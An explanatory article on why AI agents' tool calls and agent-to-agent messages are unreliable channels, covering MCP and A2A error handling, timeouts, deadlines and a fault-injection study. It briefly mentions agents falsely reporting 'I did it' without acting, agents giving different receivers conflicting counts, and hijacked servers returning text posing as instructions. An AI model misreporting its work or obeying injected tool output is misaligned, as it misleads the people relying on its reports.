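# The "network is reliable" fallacy in AI agents: tool calls and agent-to-agent messages as unreliable channels

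## What the fallacy is, and how agents call tools and each other

The fallacies of distributed computing are eight false assumptions that programmers tend to make when they first write software whose parts communicate over a network. The first is "the network is reliable". A programmer who believes it writes code that sends a request and assumes an answer will come, and the code works until a request or its answer is lost.

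An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until it stops. Many of these actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software together with the result or error that comes back. Some agents also pass work to other agents by message. Tool calls and messages can fail in all the ways other remote requests can, but it is easy to repeat the old mistake and write the software around an agent as if they never fail.

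### The list and its first item

The list comes from Sun Microsystems. According to APNIC's *21 years and counting of ‘eight fallacies of distributed computing’* (2025), Bill Joy and Tom Lyon of Sun's founding group collected the first four fallacies, L. Peter Deutsch added three, and James Gosling added the last. In order, the false beliefs are that the network is reliable, latency (the delay before an answer) is zero, bandwidth is infinite, the network is secure, its topology (the layout of its links) never changes, it has a single administrator, transport costs nothing, and the network is homogeneous. In a 2021 podcast interview, Deutsch proposed a ninth that extends the one about security: "The party you are communicating with is trustworthy."

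The "network is reliable" fallacy is the belief that whatever one computer sends, the other receives. The Internet Protocol, which carries the internet's packets of data, doesn't guarantee this. Protocols in the layer above it, chiefly TCP, have solved part of the problem for decades by detecting missing packets and sending them again. But TCP masks only lost messages, not crashes, according to *Fault Tolerance*, lecture notes for a university course by Kuz and Heiser (2020). If the program on the receiving machine crashes just after reading a request, the caller gets no answer even though TCP delivered the request.

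### Why a remote call cannot pass for a local one

The fullest argument on this point, *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994), also came out of Sun. It criticized a then-popular design in which a programmer would write a call the same way whether its target was in the same program or on another continent, and the underlying system would handle delivery.

They grant that two differences between local and remote calls might one day be hidden. Remote calls were four to five orders of magnitude slower when they wrote, but hardware improves. A pointer (the address of something in one program's memory) means nothing on another machine, but a system that controlled all memory access could hide that too. They argue that partial failure and concurrency, where several callers act at once with nothing to put their requests in order, are different in kind and can't be hidden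 this way.

Partial failure means that one part of a system fails while the others keep running and may not detect it. This rarely happens on a single machine. A function that fails still ends, and if something worse happens, either the whole application crashes or the operating system can detect which part failed. A network has no equivalent of the operating system to do this, and the caller cannot distinguish a broken link from a dead machine at the other end. The caller therefore cannot tell how much of the work was done, and better code on the caller's side cannot provide that information.

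Waldo and colleagues conclude that using one style for both local and remote calls causes problems either way. If designers treat every call as local, the system is fragile because it doesn't handle the extra failures of remote calls. If they treat every call as remote, even the simplest program has to include code to handle failures that cannot happen to it.

In their best illustration, a programmer's application puts jobs on a queue that another application works through. The first application keeps crashing when it reaches its timeout, the limit on how long it waits for an answer, so the programmer makes it retry until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but some jobs now run two, three or four times because several of the attempts that seemed to fail had got through. The queue cannot remove the duplicates, since two identical entries might be two genuine requests. A better queue would not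 have helped, because the remedy is to put an identifier on each request, and that means changing the interface, which is a fixed standard.

The other case is NFS, Sun's own network file system, which kept the old file operations (open, read, write, close) and ran them against a remote server. Administrators could let server failures reach programs as errors, but programs not written to handle them could easily corrupt their files. Nearly all administrators instead made programs hang until the server came back, so one crashed server froze workstations that seemed to have nothing to do with it.

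This argument rests on design reasoning and worked cases, and one of those cases, NFS, both supports it and counts against it. Waldo and colleagues call NFS arguably the most successful distributed application produced up to then, so ignoring the difference was clearly survivable. They say this was true for small groups of machines in one place, where a human administrator could notice a failure and fix it. An agent whose user watches every step is in roughly that position, but an agent left to run overnight has nobody there to do this.

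Remote calls that look like local functions did not die out either. The argument still supports a narrower point, that such a call needs an interface that gives the caller some way to handle getting no answer.

### The classical kinds of failure

Engineers classify failures by how the failing component behaves, because that largely determines how hard the failure is to handle. Kuz and Heiser give the usual classes, illustrated here with a server that reports the weather.

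- **Crash.** The server works correctly up to some moment and then halts. In the kind case its clients can tell that it has halted (fail-stop). In the unkind case they cannot (fail-silent).
- **Omission.** The server is running but does not respond to a request, either because the request never reaches it or because its reply never goes out.
- **Timing.** The forecast arrives outside the time allowed, usually too late to use.
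- **Response.** An answer arrives on time and is incorrect. Either the value is wrong, say 27 degrees for 72, or the server has departed from the steps it should have followed.
- **Arbitrary, or Byzantine.** The server may send anything at all at any time, including different things to different receivers.

When a component crashes, omits a response or answers late, the caller can at least notice that nothing has come back, but it gets no such signal when a response contains a wrong value. Byzantine faults include all of these failures and add the possibility of deliberate deception. Reaching agreement among a group of components when some of them behave this way is a large subject of its own.

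### Checksums and the end-to-end argument

The standard defence against data changing in transit is the checksum, a short number computed from the data. The sender computes it and sends it with the data. The receiver recomputes it from what arrived, and if the two numbers differ, the data has changed. A well-chosen checksum makes the chance of missing accidental damage negligible. But a match shows only that the data is the same as when the checksum was computed, not that the statements in it are true.

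In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) discuss where to put such checks. They consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may misread the file, or software on either machine may corrupt it while moving it through memory. The network may drop, alter or duplicate packets, and either machine may crash partway. A perfect network would remove only one of these threats, so a careful program would still have to read the finished copy back from B's disk, compute its checksum, compare it with the original's, and start again if they differ. Once the program does this, making the network perfect adds nothing to correctness. They argue more generally that some functions can be made complete and correct only with the help of the application at the two ends, because only the application has the information needed to check for success.

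A network at MIT verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, the computers that join one local network to the next, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on. Over time, it corrupted source files of an operating system, even though every hop's check passed. The files' owners had to find the damage by comparing the files by hand with old printed listings.

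Reliability at the lower levels is still useful. Saltzer and colleagues imagine a network that loses one packet in a hundred. A file of 100 packets then arrives whole about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets about once in 23,000 tries, so a program that relied only on a final check would hardly ever finish a long transfer. Retries at the lower levels make transfers faster, but the endpoints still have to ensure correctness.

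The same reasoning applies to acknowledgements, and this part of the argument is the most relevant to agents. The ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message. This was never very helpful to applications, because the receiving program could still fail before acting on the message. The sender needs what the paper calls an "I did it" acknowledgement, which only the receiving application can issue.

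### One turn of an agent's loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no connection to any network. Ordinary software around the model, which the protocols below call the client, does everything the model appears to do in the world.

Suppose a user asks about the weather in New York. The client has already placed in the model's input a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model writes a request, which in the example from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, comes down to this:

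```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "New York"}}
```

The client reads the request and sends it to a server, the program that offers the tool. The server looks up the weather and returns a result, here slightly shortened:

```json
{"content": [{"type": "text", "text": "72°F, partly cloudy"}], "isError": false}
```

The client then adds the result to the model's input, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model completes the turn by either answering the user or writing another request.

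A tool call crosses two boundaries, one between client and server and one between client and model. The first is a network connection (or a link between two programs on one machine), and everything Waldo and colleagues wrote applies to it. RPC had nothing quite like the second. When a conventional program calls a remote function, it receives a value or an exception, and its programmer has already decided what happens in either case. A model receives whatever text the client gives it, and its next action depends on that text. If the server never answers, the client code has to report this to the model in words, and the model's information about the failure is only as accurate as those words.

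### What MCP and A2A standardise

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how a client asks a server which tools it has, how a tool describes its arguments and, optionally, the structure of its output, and how calls and results are formatted. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a single open standard to replace custom connections for each data source. When the maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

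That version also dropped the protocol's sessions. Each request now carries everything a server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer, which makes large services easier to run. A server that has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier and now depends on the language model to copy it correctly into later calls.

MCP has two ways to mark an error. A protocol error means there was a problem with the request itself or the server, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. The server returns it in place of a result, with a numeric code. A tool execution error means the tool ran into a problem, such as a date in the past or a failed call to another service. It comes back as an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true and an explanation in plain text. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors* page, a guide for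 developers, gives the example of a tool that reads notes. When asked for a note called "drafts", the tool returns an error explaining that no such note exists and that the only known one is "welcome", so the model can try again with the right name. Under the specification, clients should show the model tool execution errors and may show it protocol errors, but according to the guide, the model never sees protocol errors.

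If no reply arrives, there is no result to carry an `isError`, and the client has to produce an error itself. The base specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), states that software presenting a local error in the protocol's own format should make sure nobody can mistake it for an error from the other side. This is the right distinction, because a refusal from the server and a missing reply call for different next steps. Whoever writes the client decides whether the text that the model reads preserves it.

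The Agent2Agent protocol, A2A, does a similar job for delegation. Google published it in April 2025 for communication between independent agents which, in the words of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, are "potentially opaque" to one another. As Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains, it standardises four things:

- an agent card, which is a public file stating who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it;
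- a task, the unit of work, with an identifier and a current state;
- a message, made up of text, files or structured data;
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced.

An agent that delegates work sees the other agent's card and the states the task passes through, such as working, completed, failed or waiting for input, but not the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. A "completed" status is therefore the remote agent's own report of what happened. In the sample server that Ghumare walks through, the code marks the task completed as soon as the agent's function returns, whatever it returns. A2A and MCP are often used together, since an agent that accepts a task over A2A typically calls its own tools over MCP.

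### What the caller is told and what has happened

Suppose an agent has to pay a $400 invoice. The model writes a call to a payment tool, the client sends it, and the server charges the account, but the connection drops before the confirmation gets back. The client stops waiting and adds a line to the model's input saying that the request timed out. Nothing in the input shows that the $400 has been paid, and the most natural reading of the line is that the payment failed.

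The same line would have appeared if the request had never reached the server, or if the server had crashed just before making the charge. Kuz and Heiser go through these cases for remote calls in general and also conclude that the client cannot tell them apart. A caller always has to keep track of the response it received separately from the call's effect on the world, because every combination of the two can occur.

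| What the agent is told | The payment went through | The payment did not go through |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The report is correct | The server accepted the request, and the bank later turned it down |
| Error | The server made the charge, then failed while saving the receipt | The report is correct |
| Nothing | The confirmation got lost | The request got lost, or the server crashed before acting |

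The easiest combination to overlook is an error with a completed payment. The SDK described in the MCP guide turns almost any exception inside a tool into a result with `isError` set to true. The model therefore receives the same kind of result whether the exception was thrown before the charge or just after it, and it can't tell which happened unless the tool's author made that clear in the error message.

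Checking the account is the obvious next step, and often the right one. If the charge is there, the agent knows the payment went through. But a missing charge doesn't prove that the payment failed, because the original request may still be in a queue and may go through a minute after the agent checks.

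## Listing what can fail, and where an agent's output differs from a packet

The builder of an agent has to write down how each of its calls and messages can fail before choosing any remedy. Starting from the classical kinds of failure makes it harder to forget a case. The table below applies them to a warehouse where one agent orders spare parts. To find out how many pumps are left, it either calls a stock tool or asks a second agent that manages the inventory.

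| Kind of failure | Packet | Tool result | Agent's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | A router loses power, along with the packets in its memory | The stock server dies halfway through the query | The inventory agent's process dies halfway through the count |
| Omission | A router with a full queue discards the packet | The server keeps the connection open and never answers | The inventory agent ends its run without sending a report |
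| Timing | The packet arrives after the receiver has given up on it | The count arrives after the client's timeout | The report arrives after the order has gone out |
| Response: wrong value | Two bytes have changed places | The tool returns 41 for a shelf that holds 14, with no error | The message gives a count of 41, and the agent never ran the count |
| Response: wrong steps | A router sends the packet back the way it came | An ordering tool charges the account before it has reserved the pumps | The inventory agent changes the stock record, although its task was only to read it |
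| Arbitrary (Byzantine) | A hijacked router alters packets for some receivers and not for others | A hijacked server returns a forged count, or text that poses as an instruction to the agent | The inventory agent reports 41 pumps to the ordering agent and 14 to the auditor |

The table has no row for explicit errors because the same error message can result from a crash, a missed deadline or a refusal further downstream. It also leaves out failures of the caller. If the ordering agent's process dies while a tool is working, the tool continues a job whose result nobody will collect. Kuz and Heiser call such a job an orphan. A user who presses "stop" in the middle of a task can also leave an orphan behind, and an orphaned order for pumps must still be paid for.

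Faults also differ in how long they last. Kuz and Heiser distinguish transient faults, which occur once and do not come back (their example is a bird flying through a microwave link), intermittent faults, which come and go, and permanent faults, which stay until somebody replaces the faulty part. Retrying gets past a transient fault and may get past an intermittent one, but it does not help with a permanent one. With agents, even a brief fault can have a lasting effect. If the stock server returns one wrong count during a glitch, the client adds that count to the model's input, and the model reads it again at every later step, even after the server has recovered.

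The three columns hardly differ in the rows for crashes, omissions and late answers, since a missing packet and a missing paragraph affect the caller in much the same way. Timeouts and retries therefore carry over to agents fairly well. The columns differ more in the last row. A router rarely sends two receivers conflicting information unless someone has tampered with it, but a language model writes each message afresh, so an agent can give two receivers different counts with no attacker involved. The most important difference is in the row for wrong values.

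### Why a checksum cannot expose a false sentence

A packet is corrupt if the bytes that arrive differ from the bytes the sender put on the wire. The receiver can therefore detect corruption with a checksum, without knowing what the bytes mean. The careful file transfer that Saltzer and colleagues describe works for the same reason. It starts with a file that was correct when it was first written to the sending computer's disk, so the check at the receiving end has a fixed original to compare against and doesn't need to test whether the file's contents are true.

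Suppose the inventory agent writes "There are 14 pumps on the shelf" when the shelf is empty. The software around the agent computes a checksum of the sentence and sends both. Every byte arrives intact, so the checksums match. They can't reveal the error because the sentence was already false when the software computed the first checksum. A more reliable channel would still deliver the same false sentence.

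A check that reads only the agent's sentence cannot reliably determine whether the sentence is true. Suppose the shelf holds 14 pumps on Monday and none on Tuesday, and the agent sends the same sentence on both days. The check has the same input each day, so it either gives the same verdict, which is wrong on one of the days, or gives different verdicts by chance. This is true whether the check is a few lines of code or a very capable language model.

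To tell the two days apart, the receiver needs a second input that changes when the shelf changes, such as a barcode scan or a camera image, and that reaches it without passing through the inventory agent. Asking the agent to confirm its count just produces another sentence with the same problem.

A tool is usually an ordinary program, and its results can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a worker counts the pumps on a shelf and types the number into a database. The stock tool reads the database, the client copies the result into the model's input, and the model restates it in a message. Checksums can protect each transfer, as they did for each hop of the MIT network, but the number can still change between transfers. If the worker types 41 instead of 14, the tool's result will match the database but not the number of pumps on the shelf. Checking the agent's message against the database would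 catch an invented number but not the typing error, so the designer has to decide how far back towards the shelf the check should go.

Checks on the text alone can still catch some errors. Simple rules can reject a count of −3, which is impossible, or a message that gives two different totals for the same shelf, at least one of which must be wrong. A digital signature can show which agent sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, which matters if an attacker might have access to the channel, but it can't show that the count is correct.

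The receiver can check some of an agent's output using only what it already has. If the task is to add up a column of figures or write a function that passes a given set of tests, the receiver can redo the sum or run the tests. These cases are much closer to the file transfer. But a large part of what tool-calling agents report concerns payments, emails, bookings and records on other people's machines, and the receiver has to check those machines to confirm the report.

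The argument also weakens the "I did it" acknowledgement, which was Saltzer and colleagues' remedy for cases where a network's own receipts were not enough. In a conventional program, the programmer puts the acknowledgement after the work, so the program normally sends it only once the work has run. A language model can write "I did it" without having made the call, and training that rewards answers for being accepted may encourage this. The acknowledgement from the far end is still better than the network's receipt, but it can't be the last check.

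### Silent errors in classical systems

Ordinary machines also return wrong answers without raising an error, and some cases are worse than the swapped bytes at MIT. An engineer who has run large systems may therefore object that none of this is new.

*How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (Jones, 2015) describes how corrupt data ended up in a cache at Twitter, where a service keeps frequently used data in memory. A switch had been damaging packets. The network discarded most of them, but a few got through, apparently because both of their checksums were valid. A damaged packet will sometimes match TCP's weak checksum by luck. Ethernet's checksum is strong, but switches recompute it, so it can't detect damage done inside a switch. Jones later added that a bug in an operating system's kernel had also contributed. The errors continued after the switch was replaced, until someone cleared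 the cache. Similarly, a wrong count keeps affecting an agent for as long as it stays in the model's input.

Even in classical systems, a processor can fail without signalling an error. Most system software assumes that a processor core, the part of a chip that executes instructions, either computes correctly or stops. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, a paper from Google, calls this assumption a fiction. In a large fleet of servers, a few cores that passed the manufacturer's tests sometimes compute wrong results, and often the wrong result is the only symptom. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Orthrus*, cite tests of more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud, in which 3.61 of every 10,000 had errors that could silently corrupt data.

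Checksums alone can't catch these errors, as Liu and colleagues point out. In one of their examples, a core miscalculates where in a table a record belongs. The program looks in the wrong place and returns a wrong answer in the normal way. If it then writes a new record based on that answer, later searches may never find that record. The agent's false sentence is very similar, because the error occurs before there is anything for a checksum to protect.

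*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a broader kind of failure, drawing on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Large systems often monitor their parts by heartbeats, small regular signals that a part is still running. If a server's request-handling module gets stuck while its heartbeat module keeps running, the monitor classes the server as healthy even though no client can get an answer from it. The paper defines gray failure as a mismatch in which at least one application using the system observes that it is unhealthy, while the system's own observer finds it healthy.

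In one type of incident, rented virtual machines lost their network connections, for instance because of a faulty driver. Their heartbeats travelled by a local route that bypassed the broken connection, so no repair began until a customer complained. In another incident, a storage server was running out of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the manager that distributed the work. The manager kept sending data to the server, which repeatedly crashed and restarted until the system took it out of service. The remaining servers then had more work and began to fail in the same way.

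A tool can easily fail while still responding to requests. For example, an MCP server might list its tools promptly whenever a client asks, but return empty results for every search because its database login has expired. A monitor that only requests the list would not detect the failure.

So classical systems can fail silently, just as agents can. The remaining difference is whether there is anything to compare the answer with. Orthrus, a system built by Liu and colleagues, reruns selected operations on another core with the same inputs and compares the two results. When they injected errors, it detected 87% of the corrupted data with one core set aside for checking and 96% with four, while running time increased by about 4%. This works because the inputs determine the right result and two cores are very unlikely to corrupt the data in exactly the same way.

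Neither condition holds for an agent's statement about a shelf. A second run of the model may word the same claim differently or make a different claim, and comparing the two runs shows only whether the model is consistent. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two cores. Even a model that never erred would repeat a wrong count in both runs if the count was in the input.

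An agent that accepts a false count differs from a gray failure, in which, by definition, some application detects a problem that the monitor misses. Huang and colleagues set out the four combinations of what the application and the monitor observe. They count no failure when both observe that all is well, though they allow that minor faults may be latent. The agent's case falls into this category, because the server's monitor reports no problem and the agent carries on with the order, even though the pumps are not there.

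Their remedies are still worth copying for tools. They recommend monitoring more than the heartbeat and sending probes that imitate real application requests. For the stock tool, that would mean regularly asking for a count that someone has verified. This would expose the expired login, but not a wrong count for another shelf.

### Teams of models as distributed systems

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison from single messages to teams of agents. It argues that such a team shares four properties with a distributed system, and that designers can therefore predict much of the team's behaviour from existing theory.

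- **Independence.** Each agent works from its own local context and sees only part of the overall task, as each machine works from its own memory.
- **Communication.** Agents coordinate by exchanging messages and do not share their state directly.
- **Concurrency.** Several agents work at once, so they can act on stale information or overwrite each other's work.
- **Fallibility.** Agents can stall, invent things or produce wrong output that spreads through the team, while machines can crash, fall out of step or return corrupted results.

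Mieczkowski and colleagues also concede two mismatches in the analogy. Agents communicate in natural language, which is open to interpretation in a way that a formal protocol is not. And the classical models usually assume well-defined failures, whereas a language model's failures can be "semantic and probabilistic". They think these mismatches make the analogy more useful because they show where new theory is needed. That is reasonable for a research programme, but for someone building a system now, the mismatches are also where a borrowed remedy may not work.

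Their experiments used coding tasks. Teams of one to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) worked through twenty subtasks, and the researchers varied how many of these depended on earlier ones. The theory under test was Amdahl's law, which gives the greatest possible speedup S from s workers when a share p of the work can run in parallel:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

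For five agents, the speedup limit is about 3.6 times when 90% of the work is parallel and 1.2 times when 20% is. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the speedups followed the predicted order, with the largest on parallel work and almost none on serial work. On the most parallel tasks, the teams overall fell short of the limit, mainly because of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

In a second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks. Median speedup across all runs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical run took longer than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at the same time and silently overwrote each other's changes, or began a function before the one it depended on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. But agents spent less time waiting for the slowest member of the team, as the theory predicts.

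This is good evidence for the coordination half of the analogy. Two programs or two agents writing to the same file cause trouble, and the old remedy of dividing the work beforehand reduced it. The experiments show much less about fallibility. Each subtask came with a file of tests, so the researchers could already detect wrong code, whereas an agent waiting for a count of pumps has no comparable way to check the number it receives. Mieczkowski and colleagues leave redundancy, verification and consensus among unreliable agents to future work.

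### How common each failure is, and what it does to agents

A builder needs to know which failures to expect, as well as which are possible. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) uses public bug reports to estimate the proportion of each failure, then exposes working agents to failures in those proportions.

In September 2025, Iannillo and colleagues collected 1,774 open-source repositories of MCP servers, along with up to 200 recent bug reports and proposed changes from each. Filtering left 57,240 discussion threads, which GPT-4o sorted by kind of failure and by how long the failure lasted. The categories build on the division between content failures and timing failures, for which they cite Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues' *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Two researchers also labelled a sample of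 117 threads by hand, with high agreement. About three-quarters of the threads described no failure. The mix comes from the 13,824 threads that described a failure whose kind and duration were both clear.

| Failure | How the fault injector imitates it | Threads | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | 9,841 | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words in the result | 1,889 | 13.7% |
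| Invalid output | Turns the result into the wrong type of data | 559 | 4.0% |
| Minor mistake | Alters a character in about 8% of the words | 192 | 1.4% |
| No response | Leaves the call hanging | 1,134 | 8.2% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds before returning the result | 209 | 1.5% |

Explicit errors make up 71.2% of the mix, content faults without an error message 19.1%, and timing faults 9.7%. A client can catch the content faults that produce invalid output by checking each result against the tool's declared output format. The remaining content faults, about 15% of the mix, would arrive well formed but wrong.

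These are shares of reported failures, so they don't measure how often a call fails. Iannillo and colleagues warn that bug reports over-represent lasting, reproducible problems, and 91.3% of the problems in their mix are permanent. Silent errors are probably under-represented too, since people report only what they notice, so the 19.1% may well be too low.

MCP-Injector, the program built for the experiment, sits between an agent and its tools. It appears to the agent as the server and to the server as the agent's client, so neither the agent nor the tools need any changes. A random but repeatable schedule determines whether it interferes with each call, and it logs every fault.

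The agents attempted 25 tasks, each with the tools of one real server. They ran on two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B (about 20 and 120 billion parameters), inside three frameworks: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and a planning loop from the benchmark MCP-Bench. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times with no injector, three times with an injector that did nothing, and three times with the fault mix, for 1,350 runs in all. Another language model scored the answers, and unfinished runs scored zero.

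Under the fault mix, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet 88% to 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework, compared with 95% to 100% when no faults were injected. Among tasks that finished under both conditions, scores fell by 57%. An operator who tracked only whether runs finished would have seen a slight drop.

The injector draws a fault at the first tool call and, if the fault is permanent, applies it to every later call to any tool. All but nine of the 1,905 faults it caused were permanent. In most of the affected runs, then, every tool was broken in the same way from the start, and no agent could have used them to do the task properly. The drop therefore shows how agents behave when their tools stay broken, and is not an estimate of the effect of a short outage. The experiment also barely tests retries, which are meant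 for short outages.

The agents' responses to broken tools are more informative than the average. In their case studies, Iannillo and colleagues found that agents treated the failures as temporary and retried with slightly different arguments when their access had actually been cut off. One agent went through four rounds of planning because it assumed its request was in the wrong format. An error message indicating whether the fault was likely to last might have prevented this.

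The scores also reward some of the wrong behaviour. One agent reported that it could not query its map tool and offered to try another approach. That was about the best it could have done, but it scored zero on every measure. Another did unit conversions from memory without calling its tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The researchers found 27 such runs among the 450 with the fault mix and 21 among the 450 without injected faults, so answering without tools was mostly a habit the agents already had. When the researchers gave credit only to answers with some support from tools, the drop in fulfilment grew from 58% to 63%.

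The paper's subtitle says that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance", but the evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. Under faults, the larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one did, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in share runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so there could be a sizeable effect in either direction. The larger model finished fewer runs under faults (91.1% against 95.6%), but it also finished slightly fewer without them, and its finished answers scored a little higher. Both models belong to one family and are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, so the study can't establish whether much more capable models cope better.

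Iannillo and colleagues suspect that the framework matters more than the size of the model. Agents built with LangChain lost the least, and those on the other two frameworks lost nearly a point more. They call this suggestive, which seems right. The MCP-Bench loop makes many more tool calls, so its runs had 8.6 faults on average, against 2.3 for LangChain. LangChain's smaller loss may be partly because it had fewer errors to handle, not because it handled them better.

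The injector fired an average of 7.5 faults in runs where it replaced words and let the result pass as a success, compared with 4.2 in runs with permanent explicit errors. The agents kept calling tools that returned partly random text, probably because they saw no error. The word-replacement faults swapped about a third of the words in a result for random values of the same type. A count of 14 could become 41, but in a longer result, other damaged words might reveal the error. Subtler faults, which alter a few characters and leave most of the result intact, made up only 1.4% of the mix.

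## Deciding how long to wait and how often to try again

An error message from a tool shows that something went wrong. If nothing comes back, the client has to set a limit on how long it waits, and any limit will sometimes be wrong.

### Why a slow server looks like a dead one

Suppose a client asked the stock server for a count ten seconds ago and has received nothing. The server may have died on receiving the request, or it may be working through a queue and about to answer in the eleventh second. The client has the same information in both cases, so it can't tell them apart, whatever rule it uses. Waiting longer doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a slow server might answer just after the new limit. The client could be certain only if the server and the network had a guaranteed maximum response time, which the internet doesn't provide.

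A timeout is therefore a guess that the other side has failed. Distributed-systems researchers call a component that makes this guess a failure detector and judge it on completeness (whether it eventually suspects every crashed process) and accuracy (whether it avoids suspecting live ones). A shorter timeout detects crashes sooner but abandons more work that is still running.

The best guess about why a server hasn't answered can depend on the connection. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to the official TypeScript SDK, describes a client that probes a server to learn which version of the protocol it uses. If a server on the same machine doesn't answer, the client treats it as an old server, because some old servers never answer requests they don't recognise. Over HTTP, the client reports a timeout instead.

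### Setting a timeout from measured response times

If the timeout is too short, the client gives up on work the server was about to finish. It then usually retries, which adds to the server's load. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, warns that a small slowdown can then cause a complete outage, because every request starts to time out and every client retries.

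If the timeout is too long, the caller hangs. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service with 1,000 worker threads, each of which can wait on one request at a time. The service receives 1,000 requests a second, and each takes a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests stop completing. With a timeout of 100 seconds, those 50 requests a second would occupy 5,000 threads, five times as many as the service has. About 80% of all requests then fail, including many that had nothing wrong with them. With a timeout of one second, the stuck requests would occupy only 50 threads.

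Amazon's engineers start by choosing what share of live requests they are willing to abandon, such as 0.1%. They then set the timeout to the time within which the server has answered 99.9% of past requests. If the stock server has answered 999 of every 1,000 queries within 1.8 seconds, the timeout is 1.8 seconds. Calls over the internet need extra time for network delay. If nearly all answers take about the same time, the timeout also needs padding, or a slight slowdown will push many requests past it.

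The right timeout also depends on which steps it covers. In one Amazon system with a timeout of about 20 milliseconds, a few requests timed out after each software release. Each newly started server had to open a secure connection to the service it was calling, and the timeout covered this step, which alone took longer than 20 milliseconds.

An agent makes many calls in one task, so small rates of overrun add up. If a share q of calls overrun and a task makes n calls, the chance that the task meets at least one overrun is

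1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When 1% of calls exceed the time limit, the chance of at least one overrun is about 5% for a five-call task and 39% for a fifty-call task. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces the chance for the fifty-call task to about 5%. Reducing it to 1% would require a limit that only about one call in 5,000 exceeds, and a team would need a long history of calls to each tool to set that limit. These figures assume that overruns are independent. In practice they tend to cluster because one overloaded server delays many calls, so fewer tasks are affected but each has several overruns. Either way, an agent that makes dozens of calls will routinely encounter timeouts.

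### Passing a shrinking deadline down the chain

A call often sets off further calls, and each needs a limit too. Google's engineers set one deadline for the first call and pass on whatever time is left. If server A allows 30 seconds and spends 7 of them before calling server B, B gets 23 seconds. If B spends 4 seconds before calling server C, C gets 19. In practice, each server subtracts a little more for the time messages are in transit.

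Fixed timeouts at each level waste work. In another of Google's examples, A gives B ten seconds, B takes eight seconds to get started, and B then calls C with a fixed timeout of 20 seconds. C takes the request off its queue five seconds later and starts work, apparently with 15 seconds left, but A stopped waiting three seconds earlier.

Agents that delegate over A2A have to arrange deadlines themselves. In Google's A2A specification, the configuration sent with a message has fields for output formats, notifications, history and whether to wait, but none for a deadline. Two agents could agree to put one in the free-form metadata. The client software should enforce it, since the language model has no clock and gets the time only if the client includes it in the input.

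### When the partner may need hours

A timeout based on past response times works well when most responses take about the same time. But an agent that reconciles stock records might need five seconds if the records agree and three hours if it has to read old delivery notes. A timeout long enough for 99.9% of these jobs would be hours long, so if the agent crashed in the first minute, the client would take hours to notice.

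The solution is to time the connection and the job separately. The client makes a short call to start the job and gets back an identifier. It then makes more short calls to check the job's status. Responses to these status calls are quick and predictable, so timeouts based on measured response times work for them. The job has its own deadline, which depends on when the user needs the result.

A2A supports this pattern but doesn't use it by default. Unless the client sets `returnImmediately` to true, the call that sends a message stays open until the task finishes or needs input. Ghumare points out that this is fine for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job, where a gateway may time out first. The specification is also inconsistent, since its description of the same operation requires an immediate return, so builders should set the field explicitly.

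### Progress, heartbeats, resumable tasks and cancellation

Both protocols have ways to follow or stop a long job. The MCP entries below draw on the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), its *Tasks* (which describes an optional extension), and its page on progress.

| Mechanism | What the caller learns | MCP, July 2026 version | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report | How far the work has got, according to the server | The client can ask for reports, but the server may send none | The agent streams status updates if its card offers streaming |
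| Heartbeat | Some part of the other side is running | None, since this version removed the `ping` request | No separate request, but the client can ask for a task's status |
| Resumable task | The task's current state, even after a lost connection | The Tasks extension, if both sides support it | Part of the core protocol |
| Cancellation | Whether the server accepted the request to stop | The client should cancel a call that times out, but the server may be unable to stop | The client may ask, but success is not guaranteed |

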